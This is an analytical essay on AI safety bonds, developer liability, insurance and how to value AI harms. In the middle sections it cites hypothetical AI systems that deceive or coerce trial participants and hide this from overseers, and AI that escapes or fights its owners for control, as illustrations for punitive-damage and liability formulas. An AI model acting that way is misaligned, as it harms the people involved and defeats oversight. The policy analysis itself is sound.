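Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1% chance of forfeiting its bond in a given year and a careless one has a 2% chance. With a $500 million bond, their expected annual losses are $500,000 and $10 million. The difference of $9.5 million is less than 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, so it would probably not keep the careless developer out. With a $50 billion bond, the difference would be $950 million a year, which investors could not easily ignore, but few companies could raise $50 billion for a bond.

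Investors also consider the company's expected growth, and they do not pay for harm beyond what they have invested. A company could therefore raise the money for a bond because investors expected large profits, even if they thought its safety work was poor. The bond would show that the company had access to capital, but evidence of safe practice has to come from elsewhere, such as test results, audits and records of past incidents. The agencies that dropped the 20% down payment from their mortgage rule in 2014 similarly relied on direct checks of borrowers' income and debts.

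### Why one fixed sum would not suit every developer

The largest technology companies could post a bond that a smaller developer could not afford. The table shows their planned 2026 capital spending on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets, as reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. The last column shows how many days of that spending would equal a $1 billion bond.

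| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Days of spending equal to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 1.7 |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion | 1.8 |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | 2.1 |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | 2.5 |
| SpaceX, including xAI | up to $88 billion | 4.1 |

For a developer just above New York's revenue threshold of $500 million, the same $1 billion bond would equal two years of revenue. The company would have to borrow the money or sell shares. The bond could earn interest, so its yearly cost would be the difference between that interest and the return investors demanded. If the difference were 10 percentage points, the bond would cost $100 million a year. That is a fifth of the smaller company's revenue but less than 0.1% of the nearly $134 billion in profit that Microsoft made in its latest fiscal year.

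All of the companies in the table except Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning they spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in. They could still raise $1 billion without much difficulty. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have relied more on outside investors, so their cost of posting a bond would depend on how willing investors were to fund AI companies at the time.

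A fixed bond could therefore exclude a careful small developer while hardly affecting a careless large one. Down payments mostly avoid this problem because they are a percentage of the price, so a buyer with less money can choose a cheaper house. A regulator could set the bond as a percentage of revenue, but a new company with little revenue might then post a small bond for a model capable of as much harm as a larger rival's.

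### What a developer could pledge

A developer that could not spare cash might offer other assets. The regulator would need to know who could seize each asset, who would buy it and what it would be worth after an AI disaster, which could be well below today's price. If an asset would lose a fraction f of its value in the disaster, the developer would have to pledge an amount worth B ÷ (1 − f) today to cover a bond of B. A $1 billion bond would require about $1.4 billion of an asset that would fall by 30%, or $5 billion of one that would fall by 80%.

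If an independent custodian held a developer's cash and Treasury bills (short-term loans to the US government) in a separate account, the regulator could take them under the terms of the bond without a foreclosure sale. Cash doesn't have to be sold, and Treasury bills have a very large market and repay their face value within a year, so both should keep nearly all their value unless the disaster disrupted the financial system itself. The account must be separate because money in the developer's ordinary accounts could go to its other creditors in a bankruptcy.

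A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay when the regulator presents specified documents. The bank then seeks repayment from the developer. The regulator doesn't have to seize or sell anything, and the bank must pay even if the developer collapses. But the regulator depends on the bank being able to pay, and a disaster that ruined the developer could also hurt a bank that had lent heavily to AI companies. Letters of credit also expire, and a bank might refuse to renew one just as the risk was rising, so the regulator would need the right to collect the money before the letter ran out.

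A regulator could take a legal claim on a developer's data centers and chips, much as a mortgage lender does on a house, but a bankruptcy court could delay the seizure. Lenders may already have a claim on the equipment, and a developer that rents its computing power has none to pledge. The likely buyers are cloud companies and other AI developers, which might pay well if the disaster resulted from one company's mistake. If it led governments to restrict AI training everywhere, demand for the equipment would fall just as several developers might be trying to sell. The chips would also lose value as newer ones came out, and selling them to another developer would give it the means to train more dangerous models.

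A developer could pledge its own shares to the regulator, which would hold them and sell them to investors after a disaster, although a private company's shares may have no ready market. This is the weakest form of financial security considered here. A share is a claim on what the company has left after paying its debts, so the shares might be worthless if the company owed more in damages than it owned. Like coal companies' guarantees of their own clean-up costs, the pledge adds no outside money.

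Model weights are the numbers that store what a model learned in training. A court could order the developer to hand over a copy, but the regulator would also have to make sure the company had kept none. Only another AI company could make much use of the weights, and it might not want a model that had just caused a disaster. The government might prohibit the sale anyway. If the disaster began with someone stealing and publishing the weights, there would be little left to sell. Taking the model out of use could still punish the developer, but it would not produce money for victims.

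### Wrong-way risk and falling house prices

All collateral can fall in price. With wrong-way risk, the price falls just when the creditor has to sell, so a regulator has to estimate what an asset would be worth if the trigger had already occurred.

The housing crash was a severe case, and most individual defaults have little effect on house prices. A family that loses its income and stops paying usually leaves the lender with a house worth about as much as the one next door. But the disaster that triggers forfeiture of a developer's bond could also destroy the value of the developer's shares or model. A mortgage lender can also reduce its risk by lending in many towns, while a regulator would deal with a handful of frontier developers that depend on similar chips and many of the same investors.

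Technology shares can fall sharply without any disaster. On October 30, 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology stocks, lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes this partly to concern about AI spending and a weak forecast from the chip maker Intel. A fall caused by an AI disaster could be far larger. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, warned in the same article that trouble at the largest technology companies could spread through the wider economy. If it did, it could also weaken the banks that issue letters of credit.

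Houses also tend to recover some of their value, because people still need somewhere to live. FHA's average loss on the mortgages it resolved fell from 54% of the unpaid balance in 2016 to about 27% in 2025, and HUD attributes the decline mainly to rising house prices. A regulator that held shares in a bankrupt developer, or held a model that no one was allowed to run, might wait years and still recover nothing.

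Regulators could ask developers to add to the bond whenever the pledged assets fell in value. This would help with a gradual decline, but a developer that had just caused a disaster might have no money to add. Cash and Treasury bills avoid most of the problem, but for a company that depends on outside funding, they are the most expensive assets to set aside. A regulator could accept shares or chips to keep smaller developers in the market, but these are the least reliable security, and smaller developers are the least able to replace them if they lose value.

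## How money at risk changes the care a developer takes

The fourth premise is that a developer that stands to lose money will take more care to avoid a disaster. Economists have a standard model of how much care people take to prevent accidents. It partly supports the premise, but it also shows that some bonds would secure money for victims without making the developer more careful.

### The judgment-proof problem

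Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that people and companies unable to pay for all the harm they might cause, called judgment-proof, tend to take too little care and engage in risky activities too often. One example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, set out the model in a form that suits a safety bond. Applied to a company, it assumes that the company chooses its spending on care, x, to make this total as small as possible:

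x + p(x) × min(h, w)

Here p(x) is the chance of a disaster, which falls as spending on care rises. The harm is h, the most the company can lose is w, and min(h, w) is the smaller of the two. In the model, liability is strict and the company cares only about its average cost.

Society would want the company to minimize x + p(x) × h instead. The two totals are the same if the company can pay for all the harm. If it can't, the company's total doesn't depend on h. Society benefits from more spending until the last dollar reduces expected harm by one dollar, or −p′(x) × h = 1, where p′(x) is the change in the chance of disaster per extra dollar. The company stops at a lower level of spending, where −p′(x) × w = 1.

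Suppose an AI disaster would cause $50 billion of harm and the developer has $5 billion to lose. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year would cut the yearly chance of the disaster from 2% to 1%. The table shows what the safeguard is worth, before subtracting its cost, for disasters of different sizes.

| Harm from the disaster | Yearly benefit to society | Yearly benefit to the developer |
|---|---|---|
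| $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $50 million |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $50 million |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $50 million |

If a $200 million safeguard cuts the chance of a $50 billion harm by one percentage point, society's expected gain is $500 million. A developer with $5 billion to lose would gain only $50 million, so it does not buy the safeguard. It would need at least $20 billion to lose before the safeguard was worth buying. Doubling its stake to $10 billion would not change that decision, although a real developer could choose among many smaller precautions and would probably take a few more of them.

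The problem also affects whether a developer releases a model. Suppose the model is worth $300 million a year to the company and nothing to anyone else. Without the safeguard, the company's expected loss is $100 million a year (2% of $5 billion), so releasing the model looks profitable even though the expected harm to society is $1 billion a year.

Shavell pointed out in 1986 that a negligence rule can do better than strict liability, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. If courts treated the $200 million safeguard as proper care, buying it would remove the developer's whole expected loss, and $10 billion at stake would be enough. But fault is hard to prove in AI cases, and courts applying negligence rarely ask whether a company should have built the product at all, as Weil pointed out in the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024).

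There is evidence that companies behave roughly as the model predicts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites studies of environmental hazards, including Judson Boomhower's work on oil and gas drilling, as strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks.

### When a bond adds no deterrence

A large bond would not make a developer more careful if the developer already stood to lose that money in a disaster. Suppose a developer has $5 billion that a court could take, and it moves $2 billion of this into a bond account. After a $50 billion disaster, it would lose the $2 billion bond and the remaining $3 billion. Its total loss would still be $5 billion, so it would have no more reason to buy the safeguard than before. In general, if a court could already take w and the developer moves B of it into a bond, the total loss is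 B + (w − B), which equals w.

The victims are still better off, because the $2 billion will be available when they need it. But the bond adds deterrence only if it reaches money that would otherwise escape liability. Shavell's 2005 article notes that firms can change the assets available to pay for harm by raising capital and sometimes by shielding assets from liability.

A developer can reduce the amount it stands to lose by paying dividends. A developer with $5 billion might pay $3 billion to its shareholders before a court could rule on a disaster, which would leave it with $2 billion to lose. A $5 billion bond would keep the full amount at risk.

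Limited liability also reduces what a developer stands to lose, because it usually protects a parent company's other assets. A technology group worth hundreds of billions of dollars could train its models in a subsidiary that held only $5 billion. If the subsidiary had to post a $20 billion bond, the parent would have to supply the other $15 billion, and the group would then have enough at stake to justify the $200 million safeguard.

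Earlier creditors can also take money that would otherwise go to victims. If a developer has $5 billion in assets but owes $4 billion to lenders with a claim on its data centers, the lenders would collect first after a disaster and the victims would share the remaining $1 billion. A bond that ranked ahead of the lenders would give the victims more, but the owners would still lose the same $1 billion. Any extra deterrence would have to come from the lenders, who could charge a careless developer higher interest or insist on safeguards. Shavell similarly argues that laws holding lenders liable for a borrower's accidents improve care most reliably when the lenders can observe that care.

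A government rescue would also reduce what the company expects to lose. Trout argues that governments can't credibly promise to let an industry fail if they consider it vital to the economy or national security. A bond would help only if officials were willing to take the money from a company they were trying to save.

The size of a bond is therefore a poor guide to its effect on behavior. Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025. If the parent company is liable, each already has enough to lose in a $50 billion disaster, and a $20 billion bond would add no deterrence in Shavell's model. A sudden $20 billion liability would probably have bankrupted smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere, and perhaps OpenAI and Anthropic too. A bond could affect these companies' behavior more, but they would find it harder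 to raise the money.

A company may expect to avoid paying damages because victims cannot prove their case or because the courts take many years. A bond with a simpler test for payment could also increase deterrence by making the loss more likely, but a change in liability law could do the same without anyone setting money aside.

### Minimum asset requirements

A government could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets instead of posting a bond. Shavell's 2005 article, the main analysis of such rules, assumes that each party's assets are fixed. In that case, the requirement doesn't make anyone who meets it more careful, but it raises the average level of care by keeping out the parties with the least to lose, who would have taken the fewest precautions. If companies can raise more capital to meet the requirement, they have more at stake and may also become more careful, as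 in a 1995 model by Pitchford that Shavell cites.

However, a minimum asset requirement can stop worthwhile activity. Suppose a developer with $5 billion to lose has a model worth $1.5 billion a year to society. Without the safeguard, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, so society is $500 million a year better off with the model than without it. If the government required $20 billion in assets and the developer could not raise the money, society would lose that benefit.

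If the developer did raise the money, it would buy the safeguard and the net benefit would rise to $800 million. But if the extra $15 billion cost 10 percentage points a year more than it earned, the developer would pay $1.5 billion a year, as much as the model is worth. The safeguard's net benefit is $300 million, so if this expense counts as a cost to society, the requirement would be worthwhile only if the extra capital cost less than 2 percentage points a year more than it earned.

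Shavell concluded that the best asset requirement is always lower than the full harm. A company with assets just short of the harm has almost the right incentives, so excluding it would add little safety and could sacrifice a large benefit. The 1986 article gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm but whose expected harm is only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude some owners willing to pay the $100,000.

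These results assume that the government cannot observe how careful anyone is. If a regulator knew that the $200 million safeguard worked, it could require the safeguard, and nobody would have to tie up $20 billion. Financial incentives are more useful when developers know better than regulators which precautions work. Weil (2024) defends liability on these grounds in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that it rewards companies for finding new safety measures and not only for following established ones.

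Shavell's model also assumes that care changes the chance of a disaster but not its size. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, studied the case where care changes the size but not the chance, and found that a complete ban on judgment-proof parties could be the best policy. The example shows why. A developer with $5 billion gains nothing from a measure that would reduce the harm from $50 billion to $10 billion, since it would lose everything either way. Shavell's assumption leaves a serious gap for AI, where precautions such as emergency shutdown systems and limits on an AI model's access work partly by containing the damage.

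### Harms larger than any stake

Some disasters would cost more than any company could pay. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A developer with $20 billion at stake would have one eight-hundredth of society's incentive to prevent a disaster on that scale. This matters more if such disasters account for most of the expected harm from AI, as Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

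Weil's solution is for courts to use punitive damages, which go beyond compensating victims, to make companies pay for the risk of catastrophe when they cause a smaller harm that could have been much worse. Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million.

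Suppose the court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm was $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000. A large developer could pay the total of about $2 billion, and a bond of that size could secure the payment, even though no bond could cover the catastrophe.

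The idea could work even if companies never paid such awards, because expecting to pay should make them more careful. But they must expect smaller accidents to happen and victims to sue. If only one in ten comparable deployments led to a lawsuit, a developer would expect to pay about $200 million for creating $2 billion of expected harm. A court could correct for this by multiplying the award by ten, but many developers could not pay $20 billion, which would bring back the original problem. Weil acknowledges that the approach works poorly if smaller accidents are unlikely to come before a catastrophe.

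Companies might also learn to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. A developer could, for example, train its system never to mislead trial participants while leaving it willing to deceive people in other settings. Weil accepts that this could happen and proposes awarding punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. The court would then also have to estimate that reduction.

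Estimates of the chance of catastrophe would be hard to defend. Punitive damages would double if an expert persuaded the jury that the chance was 0.4% instead of 0.2%, and there may be little data to settle the question. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury would at least know how one system had failed.

US law is also an obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to approve awards that are many times the compensation. In Weil's example, the award is 200 times the compensation. Weil told AXRP that courts were unlikely to make the necessary changes on their own, although legislatures could.

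The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a formula that would leave less to the jury. It appears in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*, a blog post about the possibility that an AI system could improve itself very quickly, escape its owners' control and kill everyone. Hanson reasoned that for every such disaster there would probably be many near misses, and that companies should pay more the closer they came:

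D = (M + H) × F^N

- D is the damages the company owes.
- H is the harm the victims suffered.
- M is a fixed amount above zero, added to the harm in every case.
- F is a multiplier greater than 1.
- N is the number of conditions, from a list of eight, that contributed to the harm.

The eight conditions are that the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had owners who monitored it negligently, underwent a large change in its values, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole property from others. Policymakers would choose M and F. If they set M at $1 million and F at 3, an accident that caused $10 million of harm would lead to these damages:

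| Conditions that contributed (N) | Damages (D) |
|---|---|
| 0 | $11 million |
| 2 | $99 million |
| 4 | $891 million |
| 6 | $8.0 billion |
| 8 | $72.2 billion |

Because of M, a company pays a substantial amount even for a close call in which almost nobody was hurt. With these values, it would pay $81 million for an accident that met four conditions but caused negligible harm.

A developer could predict its damages more easily under this formula than under Weil's approach, but with F at 3, deciding that a system met five conditions instead of four would triple them. Weil objected on AXRP that several conditions are matters of degree, that there is little reason to give them equal weight, and that the formula is only loosely related to the risk the company took. Weil would still welcome a formula based on quantities that juries could estimate easily, and said legislators could write a good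 enough one into law.

Hanson and Weil favor strict liability, and Hanson would also require insurance when the possible harm exceeds a company's wealth. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if their own insurance costs rose by more than the added safety was worth.

Other proposals spread the cost beyond one company or collect it earlier. A plan described on Oxford Law Blogs would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay, which would give them a reason to monitor each other. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government charge developers a fee based on the risk they create, as estimated by a survey of experts. Developers would pay the fee before any disaster, so they could not avoid it by going bankrupt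 afterwards. If the survey misjudged the risk, however, the fee would be too high or too low.

### When insurance reduces risk

Insurance can weaken the incentive a bond creates, because someone else pays for the harm. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can counteract it by charging careful companies less, inspecting developers, setting conditions on coverage, refusing coverage, or paying for safety research. Trout argues in a 2025 article that insurance reduces risk only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

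Suppose the developer with $5 billion to lose must also buy $15 billion of insurance. Ignoring the insurer's profit and running costs, a fair premium would be $300 million a year without the safeguard and $150 million with it. The safeguard also reduces the developer's expected loss of its own money by $50 million. The total saving is $200 million, about the same as if the developer had $20 billion of its own at stake.

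This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has the safeguard. If it can't, the premium is the same either way and the developer saves no more than $50 million. Shavell's 2005 article shows that compulsory insurance can then make companies less careful, and that a minimum asset requirement may be better.

Trout sees the most potential in insurance against rare disasters that harm people other than the developer's customers. Customers already put some pressure on companies to fix ordinary product failures, since they can take their business elsewhere. Trout argues that insurers could also correct for competition and overconfidence in the case of catastrophes, where these may distort developers' decisions more than a lack of assets does.

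### Competition between developers

Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. This is an intuition, not a finding, but the model gives a possible reason for it.

Suppose the $200 million safeguard also delays a model's release, and the developer expects to lose $1 billion in profit to faster rivals. The safeguard would then cost it $1.2 billion. Even a developer that had to pay for the full $50 billion of harm would save only $500 million a year in expected damages, so no bond would give it enough reason to wait. Society would still benefit from the safeguard, because most of the lost profit would go to a rival. If regulators required every developer to adopt it, none would fall behind the others, whereas a bond would leave each one with a reason to skip the delay.

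The fear of going out of business can make the judgment-proof problem worse. Trout draws on a 2017 model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which owners who lose their company also lose its future profits. If a costly accident is the main threat to the company's survival, owners may take more care than society would want. If poor profits are the main threat, they take less care than the judgment-proof problem alone would predict. Trout thinks many AI startups are in the second position because they worry more about falling behind competitors than about a rare disaster.

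Evans and Gilpatric suggest minimum asset requirements as a remedy. Trout objects that such a requirement could increase the pressure on a struggling company. A developer with $25 billion that must always hold $20 billion can spend only $5 billion before it has to close. A cash bond would have the same effect, since the developer could not use the money to pay staff or test its models.

The evidence that competition reduces safety work is mostly indirect. Trout cites news reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers said safety research should be a higher priority. Neither shows how a company would respond if it had more money at stake.

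Competition can also encourage safety spending. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a market in which one developer supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. Competition generally leads those firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The developer can still spend too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of making the language model safer. The analysis covers errors such as toxic language or bad advice, which firms have a commercial reason to fix, but excludes catastrophes.

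### Developers who do not believe in the risk

A developer responds to its own estimate of the chance of disaster, which may be wrong. Suppose a safeguard cuts the annual chance from 2% to 1%, but the developer believes it cuts the chance from 0.02% to 0.01%. With $20 billion at stake, the developer would value the safeguard at $2 million a year instead of $200 million. It would have to believe it could lose $2 trillion before it valued the safeguard at $200 million.

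Weil accepted on the AXRP podcast that liability alone would have little effect on a company that dismisses the danger. He named Meta as a possible example because Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, did not believe that AI threatened human survival. Competition may also favor such companies, since, as Trout points out, the company willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the risk.

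Weil proposes requiring insurance, so that the developer has to convince a more cautious company that its system is safe. An insurer that accepted the 2% and 1% estimates would charge $200 million a year less for $20 billion of coverage if the developer adopted the safeguard. The developer would save that money whatever it believed about the risk. A cash bond would not have this effect, because a developer that thought disaster almost impossible would expect to get the money back.

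Insurers have little data on AI disasters and could also misjudge the risk. Trout argues that they would at least give rare disasters more attention than a startup would, since estimating such risks is their business. Weil concedes that neither liability nor insurance would stop a company from releasing an unsafe system that everyone had good reason to think was safe.

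## Whether the harm can be valued well enough to set the amount

Most of the examples so far use an assumed figure of $50 billion for the harm from an AI disaster. A regulator would have to justify such a figure before making a developer post money against it. The first premise is that this is possible for AI, as it is for a mortgage.

### Why a house is easier to value

A mortgage lender usually orders an appraisal before it approves a loan. The appraiser finds similar homes that sold nearby in recent months and adjusts their prices for differences. If a house down the street sold for $410,000 and has an extra bathroom worth about $10,000, that sale suggests the house being appraised is worth about $400,000. The appraiser checks this estimate against a few other sales. US law forbids lenders from pressuring appraisers to reach a particular figure.

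An error in the appraisal often does little damage. If a buyer put 20% down on the $400,000 house and it is really worth $370,000, it is still worth $50,000 more than the $320,000 loan. The lender can't lose more than the amount it lent, plus unpaid interest and costs, however badly the appraiser misjudged the house.

AI disasters have few precedents to serve as comparable sales, and no debt caps the loss. An estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty* (Costanza and Cornwell, 1992) distinguishes risk, where people know the probability of an event, from true uncertainty, where they don't. Driving is a risk because insurers have records of many accidents, while living near a dump for a newly invented toxic chemical involves true uncertainty.

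Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, points out that even the most pathbreaking activity includes steps people have taken before, and past records can help predict the results of those steps. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, for example, the cause would be new but the losses would resemble those from earlier cyberattacks. A regulator might therefore be able to estimate the cost of a particular disaster without knowing how likely it was.

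### Property damage and lost business

Damaged property can be valued at the cost of repairing or replacing it, and past sales show roughly how much profit a business lost. Suppose an AI agent disables a payment network for three days. If 20,000 shops each lose $2,000 of profit a day and repairs cost $30 million, the harm totals $150 million.

Even in this simple case, a regulator would have to decide whether the bond should cover all the shops' losses or only those a court would compensate. US courts often reject claims for purely financial losses from people who suffered no injury or property damage. The shops' claims would also add up to more than the loss to the economy, because some of their customers would buy from other shops instead.

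*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) sorts AI harms by their complexity and by how long responding to them would take. Harms with identifiable victims and measurable losses are the easiest to insure, and major insurers are already trying out policies for financial losses caused by chatbot errors. A failure that spread through the financial system would be much harder to price, because the loss would depend on how governments and other companies reacted.

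### Deaths and injuries

US agencies use a figure called the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current figure for analyses with a base year of 2025.

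At this value, 100 deaths amount to $1.42 billion and one million deaths to $14.2 trillion. The second figure is close to the $16 trillion estimate of what COVID-19 cost the United States.

Agencies use the $14.2 million value of a statistical life to judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost, but victims' families would usually recover less in court. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires commercial space launch companies to show that they can pay for harm to the public. FAA (2021) explains that the value of a statistical life doesn't suit this purpose because the insurance has to cover legal claims, not what people would pay for safety. The agency has instead counted $3 million for each death or serious injury since it issued its first launch license in 1988. Juries at the time often awarded about $1 million for a death in a transportation accident, and officials chose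 a higher figure to be cautious.

Researchers hired by the agency later suggested roughly doubling the $3 million. An industry committee disagreed in the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), although it cited an average of $5.2 million for a life lost in a general aviation accident, a category that includes light aircraft and business jets. The committee included launch companies, which would have to buy more insurance if the figure rose.

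| Value per person | 100 deaths | One million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million (launch insurance) | $300 million | $3 trillion |
| $5.2 million (general aviation) | $520 million | $5.2 trillion |
| About $6 million (FAA's researchers) | $600 million | $6 trillion |
| $14.2 million (value of a statistical life) | $1.42 billion | $14.2 trillion |

The highest value is almost five times the lowest, and a regulator could defend either one, depending on the bond's purpose. A bond meant to pay claims should use the amounts that courts award, while one meant to make developers careful should reflect the whole loss to society. The $14.2 million figure is the better guide to that loss.

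The totals for one million deaths are much less reliable. The value of a statistical life comes from decisions about small risks, and people who faced a large chance of death could not pay proportionally more to avoid it, because they would run out of money. A disaster on that scale would also close businesses and overwhelm hospitals, and multiplying the number of deaths by the value of a statistical life leaves out those harms. Even the lowest total, $3 trillion, is more than three times the combined capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX planned for 2026.

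### Privacy, trust and other harms without a price

An AI system might expose private information that nobody has yet misused, or produce so many convincing fakes that people stop trusting genuine news. These harms have no repair bill. Economists faced a similar problem in 1989, when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska. By one estimate, the lost recreation in the area was worth only about $4 million, but many Americans who would never go there cared about the damage. In *Contingent Valuation*, Carson (2012) calls this kind of loss "passive use value".

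Contingent valuation uses surveys to estimate the value of lost passive use. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes the national survey that followed the Exxon Valdez spill. In such surveys, interviewers explain the damage, describe a government plan to prevent it from happening again, and ask whether the respondent would vote for the plan if it raised the household's taxes by a stated amount. Researchers vary the amount between respondents to see how quickly support falls as it rises. The Exxon Valdez survey produced an estimate of about $3 billion, roughly $30 for each US household at the time and 750 times the estimate for lost recreation.

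Carson, who helped run the study, says that Alaska showed the results to Exxon and that a settlement of about $3 billion followed. The settlement matches the study's estimate less closely than it appears to, because about $2 billion of it was Exxon's spending on response and restoration, and only $1 billion was for damage to natural resources.

Researchers sponsored by Exxon concluded that such surveys were unreliable. The US Department of Commerce then convened a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. In 1993 the panel found that well-conducted surveys could produce estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process".

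*Contingent Valuation* (Hausman, 2012) called the survey method "hopeless". Hausman, who had edited the volume of Exxon's research, argued that people say they would pay more than they really would, and that they demand far more to accept a loss than they would pay to prevent it. He also argued that their answers may hardly change with the size of the harm, so a household might offer about as much to protect one lake as to protect ten. He concluded that many respondents make up their answers on the spot.

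Carson replies that in real markets, too, people demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In his view, a good survey resembles a referendum if respondents believe that their answers could influence policy and that they would really have to pay. He adds that leaving a harm out of the calculation values it at zero. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) answer Hausman's criticisms in *From Hopeless to Curious* but do not consider the debate settled in the method's favor.

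The size of a safety bond could depend greatly on whether a survey asks people what they would pay to prevent a harm or what they would demand to accept it. If each of 130 million US households would pay $25 to prevent a certain loss of privacy, the total would be $3.25 billion. If each would demand $250 to accept the same loss, it would be $32.5 billion. Carson notes that economic theory favors the second question when someone has already done the harm, but surveys usually ask the first because its answers are more cautious.

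A survey about public trust would be harder still. Interviewers could show respondents maps of the oil spill and describe a specific plan to prevent another, but they would struggle to explain how much trust one company's model had destroyed or how to restore it. Harm to privacy is easier to value, because investigators can often count the people affected. A legislature could skip the survey and set a fixed payment for each person, as Illinois does with damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation of its biometric privacy law. At that rate, a leak affecting one million people would cost $1 billion. The amount would be a political decision, but a developer could predict what it would owe.

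### Societal collapse and extinction

Multiplying $14.2 million by the world's 8.2 billion people gives about $116 quadrillion, or roughly a thousand years of current global economic output. This figure has no use in compensation. After human extinction, there would be no victims to pay and no court to order payment. If society collapsed but some people survived, they might have no working banks, and a claim on Treasury bills would be worth little to them.

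Trout notes that governments are judgment-proof against extinction too, so the state could not insure against it. Having the law assume a smaller loss would not help either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about nuclear power, where US law caps what operators owe after an accident but cannot cap the harm. A bond could matter for disasters of this kind only by changing what a developer does beforehand, and that depends on how much the developer stands to lose.

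### Four rules for setting the amount

Even if the regulator could price each harm, it would still need a rule for turning a list of possible disasters into one bond amount. Suppose it somehow had the following reliable estimates for one developer.

| Disaster | Harm | Chance per year | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident kills 100 people | $1.42 billion | 1 in 100 | $14.2 million |
| A cyberattack shuts down many businesses | $50 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $50 million |
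| An engineered disease kills one million people | $14.2 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | $142 million |

Suppose also that a safeguard costing $5 million a year would halve all three chances. Four possible rules would set very different bonds:

| Rule | How to find the amount | Bond |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage | Multiply each harm by its chance and add the results | $206 million |
| Smallest sum that induces care | Divide the safeguard's cost by the reduction in the chance of disaster | $908 million |
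| Maximum probable loss | Find the largest loss with at least a given chance, here 1 in 1,000 | $50 billion |
| Worst case, with refunds | Take the largest harm that could happen | $14.2 trillion |

The largest bond is almost 70,000 times the smallest, although all four come from the same estimates. Much of the disagreement over the size of a bond would therefore be about which rule to use.

### Expected damage

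A $206 million bond would cover less than 15% of the harm from the smallest disaster on the list. It would also do little to encourage care. The safeguard costs $5 million, but it would save the developer only about $1.1 million a year in expected forfeiture by reducing the total yearly chance of a disaster from 1.1% to 0.55%.

Expected damage works much better as the amount of a yearly fee that the government keeps. The developer would owe $206 million without the safeguard and $103 million with it, so it would buy the safeguard. The $103 million saving equals the reduction in expected harm to society. A fee can therefore create the right incentive with a sum many developers could afford, but only if the regulator's estimates are right and the fee falls when the developer becomes safer.

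The estimates are the weak point, because the engineered disease accounts for more than two-thirds of the expected damage and its probability has the least evidence behind it. If that probability were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the total expected damage would rise from $206 million to almost $1.5 billion.

### When the expected loss may have no finite value

For some risks, the expected damage grows without limit as the calculation includes larger and larger disasters. Statisticians call these risks fat-tailed, meaning that the probability of a loss falls slowly as the loss gets larger.

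Suppose a kind of accident always causes at least $1 billion of harm, and the chance of exceeding a given loss halves each time the loss doubles. Half of these accidents cause more than $2 billion of harm, and a quarter cause more than $4 billion. Losses between $1 billion and $2 billion add about $0.7 billion to the average. Losses between $2 billion and $4 billion are half as likely but twice as large, so they add another $0.7 billion. Every further doubling adds the same amount, so the average is infinite if nothing limits the loss.

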